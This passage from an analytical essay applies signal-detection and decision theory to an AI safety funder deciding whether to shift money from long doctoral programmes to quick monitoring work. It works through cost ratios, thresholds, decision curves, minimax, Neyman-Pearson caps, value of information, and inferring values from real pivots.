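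For any k between about 0.5 and 11.5, the funder's decision depends on which forecast it trusts. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to doubt the lowest forecasts. The LEAP experts answered about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic, so the funder can update their forecast on that report without counting the same evidence twice. If the report's likelihood ratio is 2.3 for this milestone too, the experts' 8% rises to 17%, almost exactly the threshold for a k of 5.

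## Estimating the costs of pivoting too early and too late

The funder's k of 5 is also an assumption. To estimate it, the funder has to identify what each cell of its payoff matrix contains and how large each item is.

### What each cell contains

In a false alarm, the funder loses what the ten-year projects would have produced. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives examples of how much slow work can achieve. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to help people donate much of their income to the poorest countries, now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, one researcher was trying to establish AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these examples because they succeeded, and the funder's projects will probably achieve less on average.

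In a false alarm, the funder also loses staff and credibility. Some theorists will take jobs elsewhere, along with the supervisors who would have trained their successors. Ord worries that if years pass without transformative AI, people will treat ideas about AI risk as discredited. Cotton-Barratt (2015) had raised the same concern in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, warning that if work aimed at early AI grew too large and sounded too confident, it could look silly later and make it harder to get attention for the risk. He thought people could guard against this. Neither he nor Ord put a figure on the damage. An estimate should count these losses, all of which a correct rejection avoids, and subtract the value of whatever remains useful from the quick work.

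In a miss, the funder mainly loses the chance to influence AI while the laboratories are still building it. The laboratories will have chosen their monitoring methods without the funder's help. The loss isn't total, because a half-finished ten-year programme has already produced some results and trained some people, who could turn to urgent work.

A hit causes the same disruption as a false alarm, but it produces quick work that is ready in time. That work may still achieve nothing, because the methods may fail, or the laboratories may ignore them or develop the same ones themselves. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time.

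### How a pivot that fails changes the ratio

The chance that quick work fails should be counted in the hit cell, where it raises the cost of a hit toward the cost of a miss. Suppose successful quick work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point when timelines are short, and successful slow work lowers it by 0.2 points when they are long. If both were certain to succeed, k would be 5 and the threshold 17%. If quick work had only a 40% chance of success and slow work were still certain to succeed, k would fall to 2 and the threshold would rise to 33%.

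The slow work can fail as well. If it also had a 40% chance of success, k would return to 5. A funder that counts the ways a pivot could fail, but assumes its doctoral programmes will all succeed, will set its threshold too high.

Making the catastrophe ten times as bad doesn't change k in this example. The slow projects also reduce the risk of this catastrophe, so its size multiplies both the extra cost of a miss and the extra cost of a false alarm, and cancels out. k depends on how much each kind of work reduces the risk.

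The funder can therefore set aside much of the debate about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he models, even if future generations count for nothing. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of reducing such risks are much too high, partly because they ignore the other risks that humanity would still face. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs a position in this debate, but the funder is choosing between two kinds of AI safety work and needs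 one only if it thinks a catastrophe would be worse in one state than in the other.

Disruption doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose slow research is worth 1 unit if timelines are long, and quick work is worth 5 if they are short. If pivoting loses 0.5 units through lost staff and wasted time, whether timelines are short or long, k is (5 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 3. If a false alarm also damages the funder's credibility by 0.5 units, k is 4.5 ÷ 2, or 2.25. Together, these two modest losses raise the threshold from 17% to 31%.

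### Kaivanto's red, amber and green zones

Kaivanto uses a payoff matrix of this kind for a regulator that must decide whether to restrict an AI product. A miss allows a harmful product to spread, and a false alarm blocks a harmless one. He wants to reconcile the precautionary principle (regulators shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious damage) with the innovation principle (they should fully assess how their rules affect innovation). He argues that in the weak forms of both principles, all the losses are finite and can be weighed against each other.

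The regulator's best policy then falls into one of three zones. In the red zone, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, after accounting for the base rate, that the regulator should restrict the product whatever the current evidence shows. In the green zone, the imbalance is reversed, and the regulator should allow the product. In the amber zone between them, the regulator should "wait and monitor".

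In Kaivanto's illustrations, the red and green zones begin 0.004 from the corners of the ROC plot. We can calculate the funder's zones using that boundary and a prior of 20%.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Green: never pivot | Amber: depends on the evidence | Red: always pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k below 0.17 | k from 0.17 to 93 | k above 93 |
| 0.3 | k below 1.7 | k from 1.7 to 9.3 | k above 9.3 |

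A k of 5 is in the amber zone in both rows, but "wait and monitor" misdescribes what the funder should do there. The model covers a single decision. In the amber zone, the right choice depends on which side of the criterion the evidence falls, so the evidence may already justify a pivot.

Kaivanto insists that the regulator name a specific intervention before estimating any costs, because each intervention has its own side effects. When governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, the substitutes warmed the climate, and some were toxic in animal tests. Such side effects occur whether or not the original danger was real, so they raise the cost of both hits and false alarms. He leaves the direct cost of the intervention to a separate cost-benefit analysis. The funder can't set that cost aside, because the money it spends on quick work would otherwise pay for slow work.

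Kaivanto also argues that nobody can complete the matrix for general-purpose AI models. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a medical device, but not with a model that people can use for almost anything. Some users may misuse it by accident, and malicious ones may find uses its developer never imagined. Regulators sometimes handle new products in a "sandbox", a trial limited in size and length to keep possible losses small while they learn. Kaivanto thinks his model can't justify sandboxes for general-purpose AI, because the regulator couldn't identify the costs.

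Finally, he admits that opposing interest groups contest the costs, the quality of the evidence and the regulator's tolerance for surprise. Some people also hold "protected values", which they refuse to trade for anything else, so one of the errors is in effect infinitely costly to them.

The requirement to specify an intervention applies fully to the funder, and the funder can meet it. It can construct a payoff matrix for moving half the budget to three-year monitoring projects in January 2027, but not for "taking short timelines seriously", which isn't a specific intervention.

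The objection about general-purpose models applies only in part, because the funder needs to list only the consequences of AI that its own grants would change. If timelines are long, these mostly involve programmes and people it can name. If timelines are short, the value of a monitoring method depends on what the monitored systems will be doing, so the funder still faces Kaivanto's difficulty.

Disagreement about values is less of an obstacle for one organisation than for a whole society, since a board can vote on a cost ratio. A board member with a protected value, who says that no amount of research could justify a higher risk of extinction, must still choose whether to pivot, because the slow research also reduces that risk.

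### RAND on unequal costs

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that decision-makers should plan for early AI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, before decision-makers had prepared, developers might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation might be chaotic. If it arrived in 2050, the apparent cost of preparing early would be some money spent too soon on technical staff and on ways to evaluate and monitor AI, which would still be useful.

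They counter that excessive precaution has real downsides that are easy to overlook. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't address present problems. Poorly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues add that people can use catastrophic risks to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

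Sarma and colleagues do not estimate any of these costs. The argument for early preparation is strongest for assets that keep their value, such as skilled evaluators, and weaker for quick work that goes out of date. The opposing argument is mainly about regulation. A funder imposes no rules on start-ups, but its slow research is hard to value for the same reason.

They recommend actions that are valuable in many scenarios. Such an action gives the funder a third option, which can be the best one. Suppose a team that evaluates AI systems would be worth 60% as much as the quick work if timelines are short, and 60% as much as the slow work if they are long. With the quick work worth 5 and the slow work worth 1, as before, the team is the best choice when the probability of short timelines is between 12% and 23%, which includes the funder's 20%. A compromise like this can be best at some probability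 only if the two percentages add up to more than 100%. At 40% each, one of the specialised options would always be better.

### Models of when to work and when to spend

Cotton-Barratt provides the closest thing to a published estimate of k. He starts from an earlier essay by Ord on when to work on reducing existential risk, and summarises Ord's considerations as mostly favouring setting a direction and building up the field first, then working directly on the problem later. Cotton-Barratt adds that nobody knows when the danger will come and that only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, which favours doing more direct work now.

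His first model compares a little extra work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with a little extra work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). The value of soon work divided by the value of later work is the product of three ratios:

- the probability of soon divided by the probability of later
- how relevant today's work is to soon, compared with later
- the total resources that later will receive, divided by those that soon will receive.

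The last ratio follows from the assumption that each doubling of effort on a problem of unknown difficulty adds about the same chance of solving it. If the later period will receive ten times as much work in total, an extra unit of work then does only a tenth as much good.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of three ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The first ratio compares the probabilities of short and long timelines, and the other two compare payoffs. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at short timelines came out 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at long ones. If each kind of work is useless in the other scenario, k is the product of the two payoff ratios, 15, and the threshold for acting is a probability of 6%. The median odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 18%, well above that threshold.

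In his second model, work on each problem attracts more work, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the solution is needed. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one, which makes k equal to 3 and the threshold 25%. The same 18% is below that threshold, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

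So the same group's estimates support opposite decisions, depending on whether today's work attracts future work. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates varied even more. Only five people estimated each payoff ratio, without discussing it first, and in the first model their lowest answers combine to give a k of 0.7 and their highest a k of 90. The estimates date from 2015, and many more people now work on the safety of current models, so the resource ratio may have fallen. The estimates also apply to a small amount of extra work. If the funder moves half its budget, the last grants will do less good than the first.

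*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast to spend money on reducing AI risk. In the model, a single funder controls all of this money and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows, research and influence lose value over time, and extra spending on either brings diminishing returns. As research and influence accumulate, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates.

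The table gives the recommended yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The figures in brackets are the improvement in the chance of success over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
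| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5–7% (2%) |

The figures in brackets are a rough measure of what a slow spender loses, and the loss is largest when timelines are short. To get a cost ratio, we would also need to know what a fast spender loses when timelines are long, which the main results don't include. A funder could also spend faster without pivoting, for example by spending 30% of its capital a year on doctoral programmes.

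The results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook supplied the default values and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He assumed, for example, that doubling research spending speeds up research by only 23%, and that influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. If influence loses value quickly and research is a poor substitute for it, heavy spending now can be justified even when the median arrival date is 2050.

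He put the money available for AI risk at $4 billion, based on the estimated wealth of effective altruism donors. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%.

Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of other people's research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, because the model doesn't explicitly include work that the funder hasn't paid for. A reader who checked the equations also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable, but the one he gave as an example affects only spending after a clear warning that AGI is near, which the main results leave out. A simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, has six inputs: starting capital, the rate of return,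 and the median and spread of both the research spending required and the arrival date. None of them represents what a funder loses by abandoning other work.

### Whether work has more influence if timelines are short

Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence most. There are two reasons to think work matters more if timelines are short, besides the neglect and greater danger that one of Ord's readers pointed to. The first is that today's models are then a better guide to the systems that will matter. The second is that a funder who starts with quick work can switch to slow work if AI is delayed, but one who starts with slow work can't go back and do the quick work in time if AI comes early. Ord wants more slow projects, but according to Wiblin, who interviewed him, even he agrees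 that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people working on AI safety can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. If AI improves more slowly after research is automated, they may also be able to use large numbers of AI workers that humans can still control.

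The growth of resources is a weaker reason to save than it seems. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But if all work on AI safety grows as fast as the saved money, a dollar that has quadrupled is added to four times as much work. With Cotton-Barratt's diminishing returns, it then does about as much good in 2035 as it would have done in 2027, so saving helps only if the funder's money grows faster than everyone else's.

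Forethought's more original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of the world's resources, and multiplied them together. By Taylor's guesses, the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. They estimated that power is more likely to become concentrated if timelines are shortest, and that authoritarian governments have more influence if timelines are longest.

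These figures provide the only adjustment to the size of the catastrophe that doesn't cancel out. If 2027 and 2035 represent the funder's two states, k is 5 only if quick work reduces the risk of takeover 6.5 to 7.7 times as much as slow work, because success is worth less in the early world. The adjustment is small compared with the gap between Cotton-Barratt's 15 and 3. It could also easily change, since MacAskill and Taylor call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have ranked the short-timelines future highest.

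They also distinguish between people and money. They find it plausible that experienced researchers should focus on short timelines, because these people can start useful work immediately. They suggest that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because a funder with billions of dollars may struggle to find enough good projects before 2027. A researcher and a funder with the same beliefs about AI can therefore have different values of k. The funder's k also depends on its size, since a small funder can more easily find enough good quick projects.

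Forethought tentatively favours longer timelines for work on improving the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI. That work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely with more time to prepare.

### Which costs have estimates

| Cost or benefit | Cell | Best available source |
|---|---|---|
| Value of quick work compared with slow work | All four | Cotton-Barratt: a k of 15 or 3, from the median guesses of five people |
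| Loss from spending too slowly | Miss | Cook and Corlouer: 2% to 39%, mostly from one person's inputs |
| Value of the future if there is no takeover | All four | Forethought: 29% to 54% higher for 2035 than for 2027, from two people's guesses |
| Quick work that comes too late or achieves nothing | Hit | Sarma and colleagues: a warning, with no probability |
| Slow research given up | False alarm | Ord: examples of successes, with no average |
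| Lost credibility | False alarm | Ord and Cotton-Barratt: a concern, with no figure |
| Lost staff | Hit and false alarm | None |

Every number in the table is a judgement or comes from a model based on judgements. The false-alarm cell has the fewest estimates, although the funder already knows much of what belongs in it. The funder could, for example, ask its 50 theorists what they would do if their programme closed. If 30 said they would leave AI safety for good, the funder would have a first estimate of the staff it would lose by pivoting too early.

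## Setting a threshold when the inputs are known only as ranges

The forecasts and cost estimates available to the funder support a prior on short timelines anywhere from 5% to 50% and a k from 2 to 20. β* is the prior odds against short timelines divided by k, so it could be as low as 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 or as high as 19 ÷ 2 = 9.5. The table shows the four combinations of these extreme values for evidence with a d′ of 1.

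| Prior | k | β* | Criterion (x*) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 9.5 | 2.75 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 71% | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | −0.19 | 88% | 58% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.05 | −2.50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

If the inputs in the top row are right, the funder should pivot only on extremely strong evidence, but if those in the bottom row are right, almost any evidence is enough. Nobody can show that either set of inputs is wrong.

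A funder that trusts a current forecast is in a better position, because it can compare the forecast directly with p*, which ranges only from 5% (when k is 20) to 33% (when k is 2). For any k in that range, the funder should pivot if its forecast is above 33% and stay put if it is below 5%. A funder that trusts the Metaculus figure of 41% should therefore pivot. The 8% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the 18% from the survey of AI researchers both fall between 5% and 33%, so a funder that relies on either still has to narrow down k.

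Several methods need fewer inputs than the full rule, but each replaces the missing input with an assumption.

### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the funder calculates the value of the unknown input at which its decision would change, then judges whether the true value is higher or lower. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) recommends the method to regulators and gives the example of a project with benefits of $60 million and quantifiable costs of $55 million. If such a project also caused harm that nobody could price, officials would only have to judge whether avoiding that harm was worth more than $5 million.

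The funder's break-even k is (1 − P)/P. When P is 20%, this is 4, so the funder should pivot if it thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe an easier way to think about such ratios. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%, which means a k of 9. The funder's board could likewise ask whether it would accept four false alarms for one hit.

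The board can also restate the break-even value in terms of how likely each kind of work is to succeed, which an experienced grant officer may be able to judge. If k would be 5 if both were certain to succeed, then it is above 4 only when the quick work is more than 80% as likely to succeed as the slow work.

The method assumes that people can tell whether k is above or below the break-even value. A break-even k of 4 is well inside the range of 2 to 20, so advocates of either choice can claim that the true value supports them. The calculation also holds the other inputs fixed. If P could be anything from 10% to 30%, the break-even k could be anything from 9 down to 2.3.

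### Decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006 to test whether a medical prediction model is useful to doctors with different thresholds. The curve plots the model's net benefit at each threshold, next to the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. For the funder,

net benefit = prior × hit rate − (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate / k.

The unit is hits. A net benefit of 0.09 is as good as nine hits in 100 worlds with no false alarms.

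Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with men who have a raised PSA level, 10% of whom have a high-grade cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone, no one, or only the men who test positive on a simpler test, unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. They consider a threshold that low "a stretch" for such an invasive procedure, and they consider one above 20% unreasonable. Doctors who disagree about the threshold can therefore still agree to use the model.

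The table gives the funder's net benefit with a prior of 20%, using the best criterion for each k. The net benefit of never pivoting is always 0.

| k | Threshold probability | Always pivot | Evidence with a d′ of 1 | Evidence with a d′ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

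Board members who disagree about k could all support collecting the better evidence if it were cheap, though it would hardly help those who put k at 20. The weaker evidence helps only those who put k close to 4, where always pivoting and never pivoting are equally good.

Members with different cost ratios may even be able to agree on one criterion. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a rule beats never acting if the event's rate among the cases it flags is above the threshold, and beats always acting if the rate among the other cases is below the threshold. With a d′ of 1 and the criterion at 0.28, which is best for a k of 5, timelines are short in 33% of the cases where the funder pivots and 9% of those where it stays put. This criterion is therefore better than always or never pivoting for every threshold between 9% and 33%. That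 range corresponds to a k from about 2 to 10, so members whose cost ratios differ by a factor of five could vote for the same criterion.

These results assume that the prior and the error rates are right. A medical team can check both against its patients' outcomes. It can also check calibration, meaning whether 40% of the men given a 40% risk have the disease. A model that divided every risk by 10 would still rank the men correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and decline the biopsy. The funder has no outcomes to check, so its curve only shows what follows from an assumed prior and an assumed d′.

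A decision curve doesn't supply the threshold either. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) warns against choosing whichever threshold makes the model look best. In its example, a cancer model seems useful at thresholds from 25% to 50%, but doctors typically biopsy at a cancer risk of about 10%, and at that threshold using the model would do more harm than biopsying everyone.

### Cost curves

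Cost curves allow for an uncertain prior as well. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the prior and the costs into one number, which in the funder's terms is 1/(1 + β*). It is close to 0 when false alarms are the main concern and close to 1 when misses are. On a plot with this number on the horizontal axis, each criterion is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The line's height is the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost.

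Given the ranges of its inputs, the funder could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.95 on this scale. The line for a criterion of 0.28 falls from 39% to 23%, and between 0.34 and 0.72 it is below the lines for always pivoting and never pivoting. Drummond and Holte call this interval the operating range. It includes a funder with a prior of 5% and a k of 20, and one with a prior of 50% and a k of 2. A funder with a low prior and a low k would do better never to pivot, and one with a high prior and a high k would do better always to pivot.

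If the operating range doesn't settle the question, the funder can assign rough probabilities to the points along the scale and average the cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging only over thresholds relevant to the decision, such as 5% to 20%.

But averaging cost ratios can mislead, because the same ratio can come from different costs. Suppose the funder thinks k is equally likely to be 2 or 20. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs either 2 or 20, the average cost of a miss is 11, and the threshold is 1/12, or 8%. If instead a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs either 1 or 10, the average cost of a false alarm is 5.5, and the threshold is 5.5/25.5, or 22%. With a forecast of 20%, the funder should pivot in the first case but not in the second.

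Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, found the same problem when they compared decision curves with Brier curves, a type of cost curve. The two methods always rank the same model highest at any single threshold. They can disagree across thresholds because decision curves hold the cost of a miss constant, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two costs constant. The funder should therefore estimate a range for each cost separately, and average each one before dividing one by the other.

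### A cap on misses

In the 1920s and 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a method that needs neither a prior nor a cost ratio. The decision-maker caps the rate of the more serious error, then minimises the rate of the other. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) applies the cap to misses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) recommends a cap when people can't agree on the costs, or doubt that it is morally acceptable to assign any.

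If the funder caps its miss rate at 10% and has a d′ of 1, its criterion is −0.28 and its false-alarm rate is 61%. The false-alarm rate would be 24% with a d′ of 2 and 84% with a d′ of 0.3. A similar tradeoff appeared in the 2015 paper's test on data from neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. A classifier with a cap made the more serious error 4% of the time and the other error 76% of the time, compared with 31% and 15% for a standard classifier.

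The 10% cap replaces both the prior and k, but the funder still has to justify it. With a d′ of 1, the cap is the best policy if the prior is 20% and k is about 9, or if the prior is 5% and k is about 42.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, objects that Neyman and Pearson's approach ignores how much harm each error does, even though a more harmful error should be tolerated less often. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) gives an example, equivalent to a d′ of 2, in which the two errors are equally harmful. Capping false alarms at 5% leads to a miss rate of 36%, so the two rates add up to 41%, compared with 32% for the best criterion.

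The loss can be much larger for the funder. If k is 5 and the prior is only 5%, the 10% cap on misses has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for never pivoting. Unlike a weather service, the funder also can't check whether it has kept to the cap, because it has only one outcome to observe.

### Minimax

Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture notes on radar detection, lists two difficulties with the full rule: finding reasonable losses and finding the prior. Minimax deals with the second. The decision-maker finds the prior whose best criterion has the highest expected loss, then uses that criterion.

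When k is 5 and d′ is 1, the worst prior is about 29%, and the corresponding criterion is about −0.2. The funder's miss rate is then 12% and its false-alarm rate 58%. Since five times the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, the expected loss is 0.58 whether timelines are short or long, and no error in the prior can raise it. The criterion is also less sensitive to k than under the full rule, moving only from about 0.2 to −0.8 as k goes from 2 to 20.

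The lecture notes explain that this assumes an adversary who knows the decision-maker's loss function and picks the prior that makes the expected loss largest. That assumption may suit a radar operator looking for enemy aircraft, but no adversary chooses when AI arrives. If the prior is really 5%, the guarantee is a poor choice, because never pivoting would lead to less than half the expected loss.

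A funder that uses minimax must also measure each cost relative to the best decision in that state, which is called minimax regret. In the earlier example, a hit costs 100, a miss 105, a correct rejection 0 and a false alarm 1. If the funder minimises the worst total cost, it will always pivot, regardless of the evidence, because any outcome with short timelines is worse than any outcome with long ones. The statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of rule "ultrapessimistic". Minimax regret uses only the extra cost of each error, which is 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the criterion is again −0.2.

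Manski favours minimax regret but reports Herman Chernoff's 1954 objection that an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose a funder has no evidence to go on. Pivoting is worth 5 if timelines are short and 0 if they are long, while staying put is worth 0 if they are short and 1 if they are long. The largest regret is 1 for pivoting and 5 for staying put, so the funder should pivot. Then someone proposes a 30-year endowment, worth −2 if timelines are short and 7 if they are long. The largest regrets become 7 for pivoting, 6 for staying put and 7 for the endowment, so the funder should now stay put. Manski correctly replies that such a reversal never leads to a choice that is worse in every state, but a board might still be uneasy if its decision depended on whether someone had thought of the endowment.

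If the funder can rule out some priors, it can guard against the worst of those that remain. When k is 5, the worst prior is 29%, so the criterion doesn't change for a range of 5% to 50% or 15% to 50%, because both include it. If the top of the range falls to 20%, the worst remaining prior is 20% and the criterion rises to 0.28.

### Separate thresholds for the parts of a pivot

A funder can also reduce its dependence on uncertain inputs by dividing the pivot into steps. Doctors do this with treatments. In an example from Millard and colleagues, people at risk of heart disease can either change only their habits or also take statins. The combined treatment has a higher threshold because the drugs cost money and can have side effects, even in people who would never have become ill.

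The threshold also depends on how effective the action is. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of patients and lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

Suppose the funder's pivot has two steps. One is to draft grant agreements and train a few people to evaluate current models, which is cheap and easy to reverse. The other is to close its theory programme, which is expensive and hard to reverse.

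| Step | Gain if timelines are short | Loss if timelines are long | k | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreements and train evaluators | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 5% |
| Close the theory programme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both, as one package | 3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 27% |

If P is 20%, a board voting on the package would reject it and lose the cheap step's expected gain of 0.32. If P is 30%, the board would approve the package for an expected gain of 0.13, although the cheap step alone has an expected gain of 0.53. Voting on each step separately avoids both mistakes. Every forecast from 8% to 41% justifies the cheap step and none justifies closing the programme, so the board can act without deciding which forecast to trust.

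This works only if the steps are independent. If the evaluators' salaries had to come from the theory programme, the funder would have to decide on the steps as a package. The value of a step can also depend on what the funder has already done. Once it has trained evaluators, closing the programme to hire more will probably gain less than it would have at the start.

### Which input to refine

Uncertainty about the inputs does not in itself justify inaction. Vickers and colleagues compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes home. If one has taken 30 minutes on average and the other 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) suggests, however, that doctors who are very uncertain about the benefit may want more data before they change their practice. To bring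 such uncertainty into the decision, Vickers et al. (2023) point to value of information, which is the amount by which new information would lower the expected loss.

When P is 41%, learning more about k would not change the decision, because the break-even k is 1.4, below the whole range of 2 to 20. When P is 20%, the break-even k is 4, which is inside the range, so a better estimate of k could change the decision.

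To compare inputs, suppose a false alarm costs 1 and k is equally likely to be 2 or 8, for an average of 5. The funder's P is 20%, but a review of private laboratory data would move it to either 8% or 32%, with equal probability. If the funder had to decide at once, it would pivot, at an expected cost of 0.80.

| What the funder learns first | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | – |
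| The true k | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The result of the review | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The review is worth slightly more than learning k. But after the review, learning k would save only another 0.01 units, so the funder should not pay for both as if their values added up. Which to do first also depends on what each costs. A review of private data might take months and need a laboratory's consent, while the funder could survey its 50 theorists about their plans in a week. If the survey cost 0.01 units, it would be worth doing even if it provided only a tenth of the value of knowing k exactly.

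## What real pivots and safety commitments reveal about thresholds

An organisation that has pivoted has in effect chosen a threshold, even if it never calculated one. If we know the probability it gave to short timelines, we can work out which cost ratios would justify its decision. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) calls this "reverse engineering" and uses it to examine standards of evidence in science and medicine.

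### Inferring values from a threshold

Many scientific fields accept a finding only if it is significant at the 0.05 level, which sets the criterion at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When d′ is 2, the likelihood ratio at this criterion is 3.63, so the convention is the best policy only if β* is also 3.63. Many combinations of prior odds and k give that value. For example, a false alarm must be almost twice as bad as a miss if false hypotheses outnumber true ones by 2 to 1, but a miss must be almost three times as bad as a false alarm if the ratio is 10 to 1.

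Some philosophers argue that a significance level of 0.05 is too strict when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument leaves out the base rate. Even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, 0.05 is right for a d′ of 2 when there are 36 false hypotheses for every true one. The convention can also be too lenient. If there are six false hypotheses for every true one and a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, β* is 12 and the significance level should be close to 0.01.

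Their tuberculosis example uses a 1971 estimate, based on physicians' judgements, that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. They apply this ratio to both the United States and Zambia's Lusaka province, and assume a test with a d′ of 1. In the United States, where they put the prevalence at 0.05%, β* is 5 and the best cut-off flags 1.6% of healthy people. In Lusaka province, where the prevalence was 0.87%, β* is 0.28 and the best cut-off flags 78% of healthy people.

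Tuberculosis is up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. If doctors applied the general population's cut-off to prisoners, they would be acting as if k were about 23 instead of 400. Kaivanto and Steel say we can interpret such a policy as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives. But they call the inferred values a "rational reconstruction", which may have nothing to do with anyone's motives. The doctors may never have thought about prisoners, just as a scientific field may use a threshold of 0.05 out of habit.

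The method is simpler for a pivot if the actor states its probability of short timelines after seeing all the evidence, because we then need neither the prior nor d′. An actor that pivots at 20% behaves as if k were at least 4, since p* is 1/(1 + k). Its k could be higher, because it might also have pivoted at 10%. If it didn't pivot at 10% last year and its payoffs haven't changed, k is between 4 and 9.

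### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. In spring 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had also covered subjects such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) cites as evidence the flow of inputs into AI development and the speed of recent progress. The organisation also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. It originally called AGI by 2030 "plausible" without giving a probability. The pivot implies a k of at least 9 if "plausible" meant 10%, or at least 1.5 if it meant 40%.

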